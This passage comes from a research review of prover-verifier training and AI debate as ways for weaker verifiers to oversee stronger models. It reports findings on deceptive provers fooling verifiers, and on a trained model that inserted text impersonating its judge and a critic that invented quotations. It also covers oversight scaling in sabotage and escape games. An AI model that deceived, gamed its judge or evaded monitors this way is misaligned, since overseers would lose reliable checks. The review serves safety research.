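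*Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) sorts images by how easily an attacker can change the classifier's answer. The classifier had close to zero calibration error on the images that were hardest to attack, but tended to be poorly calibrated on the easily attacked ones. The pattern was less clear on the much larger ImageNet dataset, where the classifier was relatively well calibrated on the most easily attacked images. Similarly, a verifier's average calibration over all solutions could hide poor calibration on the ones a deceptive prover would find first.

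Bad calibration can also make a model look robust. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a two-class text classifier that was right about 89% of the time, although its average confidence was 50.00007% on ordinary text and 50.00004% on attacked text. An attacker who tries out changes and watches the confidence learns almost nothing from it. An average confidence of 99.98% has the same effect. A prover that learns from a verifier's scores could be slow to find exploits for the same reason, and the number of training steps it needs would then overstate the verifier's robustness. Kim and Lee's method partly guards against this by rescaling the scores within each batch, which magnifies small differences.

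### When the sender may be honest or strategic

The mixing formula treats the deceptive prover's behaviour as fixed. Economists have studied cases where a speaker's behaviour depends on how much the listener trusts them. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who must decide whether to trust a speaker with unknown motives. The speaker can build a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information, and at some point may gain by using that reputation to get a lie believed.

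In a one-shot version, the reward for lying grows with the share of honest senders. Suppose a claim is true half the time. Honest senders, a share π of the total, always report the truth. Strategic senders want the listener to believe the claim, so they always say "true". When the listener hears "true", their confidence in the claim should be 1 / (2 − π), which is 51% if 5% of senders are honest and 95% if 95% are.

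Now suppose that lying carries a penalty equal in value to 80 points of the listener's confidence. If a share π of senders are honest and the strategic ones lie about a share q of false claims, the right confidence on hearing "true" is 1 / (1 + (1 − π)q). Strategic senders gain by lying more often as long as this is above 80%. Confidence therefore settles at 80% whether half the senders are honest or only 5% are, with the strategic ones lying about half of the false claims in the first case and about 26% in the second. A larger share of honest senders raises confidence only above 75%, where the strategic ones already lie about every false claim.

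Up to that point, adding honest senders doesn't make the message more believable, because each strategic sender lies more often. What a sender loses by lying determines how confident the receiver is in the message. The closest equivalent for a deceptive prover is the effort of finding a wrong solution that the verifier accepts, so a more robust verifier could improve calibration more than a more favourable ratio would. The analogy is loose, because Kirchner and colleagues' deceptive prover is assigned its role and can't get a higher reward by writing an equally convincing honest solution.

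In the model of *Truth and Deception* (2026), raising the cost of deception makes the sender's messages more informative, so the receiver's beliefs respond more strongly to each message. As a side effect, any remaining deception has more influence. Similarly, if users of a robust verifier stopped checking the solutions it accepts, any deceptive solution it accepted would influence them more.

Deceivers are harder to identify when honest senders also make mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to senders whose own information is unreliable, and shows that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully exposed. If honest senders never erred, a single error would expose a deceiver. But if honest senders are wrong 20% of the time and deceivers 40%, an error only halves the odds that the sender is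 honest, and three correct reports more than restore them. A user who has worked with the same model for months has a record of its past accuracy, but a verifier that judges one anonymous solution at a time does not.

A helpful prover isn't quite an honest sender, because its reward depends on the verifier's score, so it has a reason to adapt its arguments to whatever the verifier accepts. In *Honesty vs. advocacy*, Kim and Pogach (2014) compare a sender who may be committed to telling the truth with one who may be strategic but share the receiver's interests. They find that neither is always better for the receiver or for a biased sender. It is therefore unclear whether a verifier learns more from a prover that reports plainly or from one that argues as persuasively as it can for the right answer.

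The ratio can also change the verifier's threshold for accepting evidence. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) analyses an idealised game in which a model answers questions using evidence supplied by searchers. A helpful searcher supplies the easiest evidence that is sufficient for an answer, while a "sneaky" one supplies the hardest sufficient evidence to make the model wrongly decline to answer. If the model is accurate enough on hard evidence, and such evidence is common enough compared with insufficient evidence, the model's best policy shifts towards accepting harder evidence. Because deception in this game causes wrongful rejections, more of it makes the model more willing to accept.

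### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary the ratio of helpful to deceptive evidence in a verifier's training and measure the effect on calibration. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the shares of training data from earlier rounds, but they did so to improve robustness, and their verifier's scores aren't probabilities.

An experiment could train verifiers with cross-entropy at several ratios of helpful to deceptive solutions, from 5:95 to 95:5, keeping the total number of solutions fixed, and test each verifier at every ratio. If the provers are frozen, the mixing formula implies that two verifiers' log-odds for the same solution should differ by a constant equal to the difference between the log-odds of their training mixes. Correcting for that constant should make all the verifiers equally well calibrated.

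Any miscalibration that remained would mean that the ratio had changed what the verifiers learned. This is likely at extreme ratios, because verifiers need enough examples of a rare trick to learn to notice it. If a trick appears in 1% of deceptive solutions, a training set of 10,000 solutions contains 95 examples of it at a helpful-to-deceptive ratio of 5:95, but only 5 at 95:5. If the verifier doesn't learn to notice the trick from those 5 examples, a constant correction can't fix that.

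A second version would let the provers keep training against each verifier. The economic models suggest that the results could be quite different, because a verifier trained mostly on helpful evidence gives high scores more readily and so rewards deception more. This version would need labels from outside the game, and it would need to report calibration error separately for ordinary solutions and for those of each new deceptive prover.

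## What happens when one player is much stronger than another?

A verifier may withstand a deceptive prover because the verifier is good or because the prover is bad, and its soundness score looks the same either way. To interpret the score, we need to know the relative strengths of the deceptive prover, the helpful prover and the verifier.

### A weak deceptive prover

Wäldchen and colleagues measure the gap between the provers in their image game. Morgana, the deceptive prover, only has to find the patches that Merlin, the helpful prover, also uses, and find them about as often as Merlin does. It doesn't have to find every patch that would mislead Arthur, the verifier.

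Take all the patches with which Merlin convinces Arthur that a boat photograph shows a boat. Some island photographs may contain one of these patches too, such as a strip of sea. Let m be how often Merlin gets the answer "boat" from boat photographs that contain such a patch, and d how often Morgana gets it from island photographs that contain one. Morgana's relative success rate is

α = d / m

If Merlin succeeds 90% of the time and Morgana 45%, the ratio of her rate to his is 0.5. The same calculation for islands gives a second ratio, and α is the lower of the two. Island photographs with none of Merlin's patches don't count against Morgana.

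The guarantee also depends on κ, the factor from the earlier bound. Wäldchen and colleagues call it the asymmetric feature correlation and illustrate it with 14 pictures of fish and fruit. Class A has six pictures of a single fish and one picture of six fruits. Class B has six pictures of a single fruit and one picture of all six fish. Each individual fish or fruit appears once in each class, so it is no evidence for either. But Merlin can use a code, sending a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, which works for 12 of the 14 pictures. Morgana can exploit this code only in the two pictures with six objects. The completeness and soundness errors are therefore each one in seven, even though the features are not evidence of the class. Here κ is 6, because all six fish share one picture in class B but are spread over six in class A.

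With 99 fish and 99 fruits, both errors would fall to 1% and the evidence would be just as worthless.

Theorem 2.11 of the paper extends the earlier bound to a weaker Morgana by dividing κ by α. Precision is the average chance that an image containing one of Merlin's patches belongs to the class Merlin sent it for. If ε_c and ε_s are the completeness and soundness errors, and B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller, then

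precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α) ε_s / [1 − ε_c + (κ/α) ε_s / B]

With both errors at 5%, and κ and B at 1, the guarantee depends on α as follows:

| Relative success rate α | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 61% |

A low soundness error proves little when Morgana is much weaker than Merlin. Arthur's measured errors are the same in every row, but when Morgana succeeds only a tenth as often as Merlin, a soundness error of 5% counts as 50% in the bound. The guarantee is then not far above the 50% expected from uninformative patches. The measured soundness error would have to fall to 1% to bring the guarantee back to 85%.

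In practice, α and κ are both hard to know. Wäldchen and colleagues argue that α should be reasonably high if Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's. They can't currently confirm that κ is small for a given dataset, but they conjecture that Merlin would struggle to find patches that exploit a large κ. On small datasets, Morgana can try every possible set of entries. For example, a census record with 14 entries has only 3,432 sets of seven.

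They tested the bound on handwritten digits, telling 2 from 4 and 6 from 9, assuming α wasn't tiny and κ wasn't huge. The guarantee came closest to the measured precision when both provers used the same method, either a neural network or a search algorithm. When Merlin was a network and Morgana a search algorithm, the guarantee was too pessimistic. Merlin had to rely on what it had learned from the training images, while Morgana could search each test image directly.

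A Morgana who is stronger than Merlin is fairly harmless, since she makes Arthur look worse than he is, but one who is too weak makes him look better. This second problem matters for an audit that Wäldchen and colleagues propose, in which an auditor tests an employer's hiring classifier with the auditor's own Morgana. The audit is informative only if that Morgana is computationally as powerful as the employer's Merlin.

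In language-model experiments, the two provers may not be equally successful even if they share a network or if the deceptive prover is given the true answer, as in Kim and Lee's work. Kim and Lee's deceptive prover stopped finding exploits in round 4, which may have been because the verifier had become sound or because α had fallen.

### A verifier that is too small or too large

Kirchner and colleagues also varied the size of the verifier, measured by how much computation its pretraining took compared with the prover's:

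| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The helpful prover improved, and the deceptive prover found it harder to succeed in later rounds |
| Equal | The provers were accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier became no more robust |

One solution from the run with the smallest verifier shows how badly training went. Asked for the age of Shawna's father (45), the prover repeatedly writes that it will define "useful concepts". It then multiplies 3 by 5 to get 190, adds 300 to get 385, and concludes that somebody paid 385 dollars.

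Kirchner and colleagues suggest a different explanation for each failure. A verifier that is too limited may be unable to check solutions, however much it trains. A verifier very similar to the prover may fail because the deceptive prover can more easily simulate its mistakes. They didn't test either explanation directly, and they can't rule out poor tuning because they tuned the data mix only at 1/1,000.

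Training without assigned roles gave a similar pattern. Verifiers with 3/1,000 to 1/100 of the prover's compute gained most, while smaller ones and the one equal in size to the prover gained less. Kirchner and colleagues had again tuned the mix at 1/1,000, but this time somewhat larger verifiers did better, so tuning probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

The sweep measures improvement from round to round, so it doesn't show that a verifier as large as the prover is easier to fool than a small one. Among the verifiers that faced fresh attacks, the larger ones were harder to exploit. But the results suggest that this kind of training works only when the verifier's size relative to the prover is within a certain range. That is a drawback for a method meant to keep up with ever stronger provers, because a verifier of fixed size will eventually fall outside that range.

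### Better provers make better mistakes

A strong prover can be hard to check even when it isn't trying to deceive. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. To compare rejection rates fairly, they used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern was similar in all three subjects and for nearly all verifiers.

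Weak models often contradict themselves, so the verifier can easily reject their solutions. Strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and reason consistently from there. In the $100 solution to the paint problem, for example, everything after the faulty division follows from it. Kirchner and colleagues had to train a model to make such errors reliably, but a strong model may make them by accident.

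Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions from either model. If half the solutions are correct, an accepted one is 74% likely to be correct when it comes from the weaker model, but only 52% likely when it comes from the stronger one. The stronger model will usually be right more often, though. If 95% of its solutions are correct, acceptance raises the probability that a solution is correct from 95% to only 95.4%. People could reasonably trust such a solution because of the prover's record, but the verifier would add almost nothing.

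Stronger verifiers judge solutions better, but the gains are limited on hard problems. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving the problems were also better at judging solutions, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, verifiers levelled off at around 65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Verifiers often worked out their own answer for comparison, and on hard problems that answer was more often wrong. Such errors played a part in 39.1% of their rejections of correct solutions to hard problems. Harder problems thus mainly reduced completeness. The main effect of stronger provers was to reduce soundness.

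Zhou and colleagues found that when the prover was strong, replacing a small verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o made little difference. With either verifier, filtering out the rejected solutions raised accuracy by at most about 10 points. The percentages are dated because the models are from 2024 and 2025, but the researchers found the same trend with a larger model and with models that reason at length.

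They also mention concurrent work by Lu and colleagues, who found verification especially effective when the two models come from different families. This fits the idea that a prover similar to the verifier shares the verifier's mistakes or can predict them. Using a verifier the same size as the prover but from another family would be a good way to test Kirchner and colleagues' explanation.

Because of these blind spots, *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) recommends measuring how often a verifier accepts wrong answers from the model it will judge. A verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its own prover tends to make. For the same reason, a low error rate against one deceptive prover may not carry over to the next generation of provers.

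When a task is far too hard for a verifier, the answers it accepts can be less accurate than the rest. Sedoc and colleagues found this on Humanity's Last Exam when they paired Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. The answers that Haiku accepted unchanged were 7.1 points less accurate than the rest, because Haiku could challenge only the answers it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. But with GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, accepted answers were 27.9 points more accurate than the rest.

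Because both models changed between those pairs, the comparison doesn't isolate the verifier's strength. Another of their tests, on graduate-level science questions, kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the prover and replaced the verifier Flash-Lite with the much stronger GPT-5.5-pro. The average exchange grew from 1.9 rounds to 14.3. Accepted answers were 97.3% accurate with both verifiers, so the stronger verifier's acceptance was no more reliable. But it was better at picking out doubtful answers, as accuracy among the rest fell from 90.7% to 80.0%.

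### Does the truth have an advantage?

A gap between the provers and the verifier would matter less if true claims were naturally easier to defend. Some theoretical protocols are designed to give honesty an advantage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes one from 2023, called doubly-efficient debate. An honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, which grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and a dishonest one gains nothing from exponentially more. But this advantage comes from the rules of particular protocols, and honesty may not have it in ordinary-language arguments.

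Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, looked for an advantage in practice. They asked four models for their opinions on 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, putting each one several times in different words, and kept the 145 on which each model's opinion stayed the same. The models then debated one another, arguing both for and against their own opinions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winners.

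All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without information about the models' beliefs, it rated the arguments against those beliefs as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to cite more evidence.

Carro and colleagues offer a possible explanation from human psychology: lying takes people more effort than telling the truth and often produces longer, more elaborate stories. Another possibility is that the debaters' beliefs often matched the judge's. When both sides argued simultaneously, the judge chose the same position in 84.5% of the repeated debates on a question, whichever models were arguing. If the debaters mostly shared the judge's existing beliefs, they would win more often when sincere, even with weaker arguments.

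The questions had no agreed answers, so the study is about sincerity rather than truth. The debaters were also only slightly more capable than the judge, and asking models for their opinions is a weak way to measure belief. Still, the result is a reason for caution when training verifiers, because a verifier that learned to reward clarity and plentiful evidence might favour the prover arguing for something it didn't believe.

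Evidence from training is also discouraging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a debater rewarded for convincing a judge of the truth improved only slowly. The paper predicts that training current models to debate will lead them to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless something restricts them. Any advantage also depends on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised people's accuracy but had mixed effects on weaker models.

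Any natural advantage correct solutions may have had in Kirchner and colleagues' early rounds was too small to withstand training. Later verifiers lasted longer, so the advantage seems to have come largely from what the verifier had learned to check.

### Attacks that were not in the training data

A verifier will eventually meet a deceptive prover that is stronger than its training partner or uses different tricks. The closest large study of this problem is about classifiers rather than verifiers. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained language models of many sizes for tasks such as detecting spam, then attacked them by inserting short strings of text. In each round of adversarial training, they added successful and unsuccessful attacks on the current model to its training data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success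 rate from over 90% to under 20%.

Whether this robustness carried over depended on how the new attack differed from the old one:

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search guided by the model's gradients | The same search, run for longer | Robustness held at every size |
| Search guided by the model's gradients | A weaker search without gradients | Robustness carried over at every size |
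| Random strings | Search guided by the model's gradients | Small models improved somewhat, large ones hardly at all |
| String at the end of the text | String nine-tenths of the way through | Large models kept most of their robustness, small ones less |
| String at the end of the text | String at the beginning | No size kept its robustness reliably |

Models trained against a strong attack were therefore protected from weaker ones, but models trained against a weak attack were poorly prepared for a strong one. This is a reason to train a verifier against the strongest possible deceptive prover. The last row is more worrying, because moving the string to the beginning seems like a small change to a person. A deceptive prover that switched from making arithmetic slips to misreading the question might be making a larger change.

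As with altered images, the parallel is imperfect, because these strings were mostly gibberish rather than coherent arguments. But variety also seems to matter for attacks in ordinary language. In *CHASE* (2026), a chat model trained against a single family of attacks improved much less on unfamiliar families than one trained against a model that had learned to attack, whose attacks were more varied.

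Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation attack and defence require. At any given model size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could return to a 2% success rate without doubling its own. The attacker's advantage was smaller against larger models. If that trend continues, the defender could eventually gain the advantage, but it hadn't at any size they tested.

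### As the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen model becomes more capable than its overseer. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If the overseer's rating at a particular game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

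1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer 400 points behind therefore wins one game in 11. Engels and colleagues related these ratings to each model's general ability, which they took from a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They then estimated the chance of success against an opponent 400 points more capable in general:

| Game | As general ability rises | Estimated success |
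|---|---|---|
| Debate: a judge picks the correct side | Judges improve, debaters stay about level | 51.7% |
| Mafia: villagers identify a hidden killer | Both improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code: an auditor looks for sabotage | Saboteurs improve faster than auditors | 10.0% |
| Wargames: a monitor stops a simulated AI from escaping | Monitors improve, the escaping AI stays about level | 9.4% |

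Debate looks by far the best, but a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so the estimate means almost no successful oversight at that gap. This is true even though more capable overseers do better at debate.

These estimates assume that people use the best available chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so a chain helps only if overseeing is easier than escaping oversight. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill at both tasks, and an overseer starts 400 points ahead of an equally capable opponent. Against an opponent 400 points more capable, the overseer wins 50% of the time. With one model halfway between them, the overseer at each step is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. Without the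 head start, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time and the two-step chain 6%.

Engels and colleagues' model of skill also includes a minimum level of general ability, below which a player is incompetent and small improvements don't help. Kirchner and colleagues' smallest verifier may have been below this minimum.

In the code game, more capable saboteurs did better mainly because their sabotage worked more often. When it worked, it was no harder to detect than a weaker model's. This differs from Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, perhaps because deliberate sabotage takes skills that ordinary problem-solving doesn't train. However, the saboteurs were only prompted, and training them against the auditor would probably have taught them to hide their sabotage better.

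## Does it help to hear both provers on the same question?

A verifier that sees only a deceptive prover's argument has to find the flaw by itself. In a debate, the other prover can point out the flaw, such as the faulty division in the $100 solution to the paint problem. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier scored each solution separately, without this help.

The deceptive prover can object too, and may invent an error in the $75 solution. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), lying has to be harder than refuting a lie for debate to favour the truth. Experiments suggest that debate usually helps when people judge. The results are mixed when weaker models judge, and in theory there are questions on which an honest debater can't refute the lie.

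### What the theory promises

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares the questions a judge can settle with and without a debate. The judge can do only a feasible, or polynomial, amount of work. A judge who assesses answers directly can settle questions in NP, the class in which every "yes" has a proof short enough to check. For example, a finished timetable without clashes proves that such a timetable is possible. With a debate between perfect players, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes NP, and most theorists believe it is much larger.

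A typical PSPACE question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A written proof would need a reply to every sequence of moves the second player might try, and there are far too many to list. But two debaters can settle the question by playing the game. The debater who claims that the first player can win plays that side, the other plays the second player, and the judge only has to check who won. If both play perfectly, the debater making the claim wins exactly when the claim is true.

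The idea is older than AI debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 1981 work by Chandra and others. In 1997 Feige and Kilian proved stronger results about an efficient verifier that judges between two competing provers with unlimited computing power.

Training with two provers doesn't bring this gain by itself. In a comparison by Hammond and Adam-Day, the Merlin-Arthur classifier has two provers but reaches only MA, because Arthur sees a single message from one of them. MA is a version of NP that allows randomness and a small chance of error. A rival isn't strictly necessary either, since a verifier that can question one prover over many rounds also reaches PSPACE. If it can question two provers who share a goal but can't communicate, it can check their answers against each other and reaches NEXP, where proofs may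 be exponentially long. The gain therefore comes from the exchange. A rival is attractive in practice because it chooses what to challenge, so a weak verifier doesn't have to think of the right questions.

These results assume perfect play. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two agents competed to convince a classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

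### Experiments up to 2024

Michael and colleagues tested debate with people in every role. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, argued and judged hard questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. In the consultancy condition, one person argued for an answer that was equally likely to be right or wrong. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter.

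The mistakes suggest that the gap would widen with more skilled debaters. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater would do less often. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the consultant had withheld the relevant evidence from the judge, which a better consultant would do more often. When GPT-4 did the arguing instead, Michael and colleagues found no difference between the two formats, possibly because the model wasn't yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

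*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found an advantage with language models as debaters, again on stories that the judge couldn't read. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the story. So some of the advantage came from debaters giving the judge evidence from the story, which doesn't help a verifier that already has the whole solution.

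In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, code, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was random. Consultancy is a weak baseline in that setting, because half the time the judge hears only a case for the wrong answer, and a judge who believed every consultant would do no better than chance. Debate was only slightly better than having the judge answer without help.

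Kenton and colleagues trained neither the debaters nor the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters to win debates against copies of themselves. This training made model judges more accurate on reading comprehension questions. Training consultants to persuade the judge did not. Persuasive skill seems to help the judge only if an equally skilled opponent argues the other side.

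### Checking code with one prover or two

Hammond and Adam-Day went further and trained both the provers and the verifier in their code experiment. It covered 4,877 programming problems, with a limit of 150 words on each message. The main formats were:

| Format | What the verifier hears |
|---|---|
| Single message | One prover makes one case for accepting the program |
| Questioning one prover | One prover argues for acceptance and answers the verifier's questions |
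| Questioning two provers | Two provers share a goal, and neither sees the other's answers |
| Debate | One prover argues for acceptance and one for rejection, and both answer questions |

Debate improved on a verifier trained alone, but by less than questioning did. Questioning either one prover or two provers with a shared goal gave an improvement of about 11%. Questioning two provers with a shared goal also left the fewest programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts.

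Debate did worse because its judge rejected too many programs. Hammond and Adam-Day's leading explanation is that the prover arguing for rejection only needs to make one bug sound plausible, while the prover arguing for acceptance has to defend every line.

Much of this may be due to training the verifier only on its correct guesses. When the true label replaced some of the guesses (in 80% of the training exchanges at first, falling steadily to none), debate became more accurate and did particularly well at reducing the number of programs that the verifier always got wrong. The experiment doesn't settle whether a rival is better than a second witness, but it does show that a debate can fail because the verifier believes too many objections, as well as too many defences.

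### How far to trust a judge's confidence

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half of them held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. Over 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 consultancies, it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

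In the consultancies, judges heard only one prover. From the figures that Rahman and colleagues report, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. That is decent completeness but very poor soundness. About half of the judges who started with the right answer changed their minds after a consultant argued against it.

Debate outperformed consultancy by 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and by 4.7 points for the sceptics, though the 4.7-point difference could be due to chance.

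Rahman and colleagues also measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if the judge was right, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% gets 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so those who heard a consultant would have done better by always saying 50%. The debate judges were right 70% of the time and would have scored about 0.21 by always stating 70% confidence. Both groups were overconfident, especially when their confidence exceeded 80%.

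The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment were fairly well calibrated overall, though they too were overconfident when they felt most sure. The scoring gave them a strong reason to be careful. Each question's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said 80% lost 0.32 points if right and 2.32 if wrong. The judges also saw the right answer after every debate, so they could learn from being fooled. Differences in the people and the questions could also explain the better calibration, but this kind of feedback would be easy to give to other judges.

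*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports more evidence on confidence. The study recruited 507 people for several experiments on little-known technologies, choosing them so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in turns of up to 100 words. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that may be noise. Although 57.6% is not far above chance, confident verdicts were right more often. Across the debates in the single-judge and group experiments, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those with a confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident, but someone could act on those and send the rest for further checking, as long as they didn't read a confidence of 85 as an 85% probability of being right.

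### Weaker models as judges

The same study found no consistent benefit for language models. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The comparison with people is uneven, though, because the human judges started below 50%, while most of the larger models already knew the answers and had little room to improve. So the researchers also instructed models to hold true or false beliefs about each topic. Debate then significantly improved two of the five proprietary models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a model that sticks to a false belief in this test may only be following its instructions, so it is a poor substitute for a judge who is sincerely mistaken.

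*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives a better account of when model judges benefit, and it does not force any model to lie. One model proposes its own answer to a coding or logic problem, and a critic decides whether to agree. The paper compares this debate with a consultant that defends an answer it chose. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, debate raised a score that counts right and wrong answers equally by 7 to 16 points. It made no difference in the other two.

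In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and once it had spoken, judges became much less likely to check the answer themselves and took the critic's word instead. The benefit was mainly in soundness, with judges accepting 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. Letting the two sides rebut each other added no measurable benefit beyond the critic's first statement. The paper acknowledges that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it is easy to test whether a critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones before relying on a debate.

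None of those debaters had trained against their judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, using the verdicts of a weaker, frozen judge as the reward. Without the critic, the model learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. The judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer when the critic was included. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward was based on the true answers.

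This required a limit on the length of the critic's responses. In early trials without one, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge. In concurrent work, Wells and colleagues found much the same. Solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

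### Training the judge on debates

A frozen judge can't learn from such tricks. *Beyond Risk Cues* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) trains a judge on debates about whether online videos promote scams. In its system, ScamCourt, one trained model argues for both the prosecution and the defence, without being told which side is right. Each side makes an opening statement and then a rebuttal. A program checks that every quotation appears in the video's text and that every cited frame exists. The judge then reads the arguments alongside the video's text and frames.

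A debater might argue differently about a video it had trained on than about a new one, and the judge would then train on debates unlike those it would judge in use. Wang and colleagues therefore split the training videos in half, trained a debater on each half, and had each debater argue about the half it hadn't seen. The judge trained on these debates, on others that GPT-5.5 had written, and on some videos without any debate.

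They tested resistance to deception with arguments for the wrong verdict that quoted the video accurately but selectively. The table gives the share of initially correct verdicts that these arguments overturned, for a judge built on Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Judge's training | Misleading argument only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 8.5% | 4.1% |
| Correct labels, no debates | 12.9% | 3.3% |
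| Debates | 2.2% | 0.2% |

Hearing the other side helped every version of the judge. Training on labels alone raised the judge's accuracy from 82.3% to 92.7%, but made it easier to mislead with a one-sided argument. Training on debates made it harder to mislead, even when it heard only one side. With a different base model, both kinds of training made the judge harder to mislead. One-sided arguments overturned 57.6% of its correct verdicts before training, 12.2% after training on labels, and 4.4% after training on debates.

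The debate mattered less than the training. The trained judge was 93.4% accurate with a debate at the time of judgement and 93.3% accurate without one. The debate did, however, reduce the rate of false alarms on innocent videos that resemble scams from 6.1% to 4.4%. A verifier could therefore learn from hearing both provers and later work mostly alone, using less computation.

This is promising evidence for training verifiers on both sides of an argument, but the attack was fairly weak. GPT-5.5 wrote both the misleading arguments in the test and some of the judge's training debates, so the judge may have learned to recognise how GPT-5.5 writes when it argues for the wrong side. Nobody trained a new debater against the finished judge. Larger models also did well without special training. One-sided arguments overturned only 0.7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct verdicts and 0.8% of Claude Opus 5.5's.

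### When neither side can find the flaw

In all these experiments, the honest side has some chance of finding the error, but in a long argument it may have none. In debates about large problems, one debater usually splits a claim into parts, the opponent challenges the part it believes is false, and they continue until what remains is small enough for the judge to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a dispute about a large change to a program that ends with the judge checking which version of a library the program uses.

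Debate fails if the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't tell where. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) calls an argument obfuscated if it contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find.

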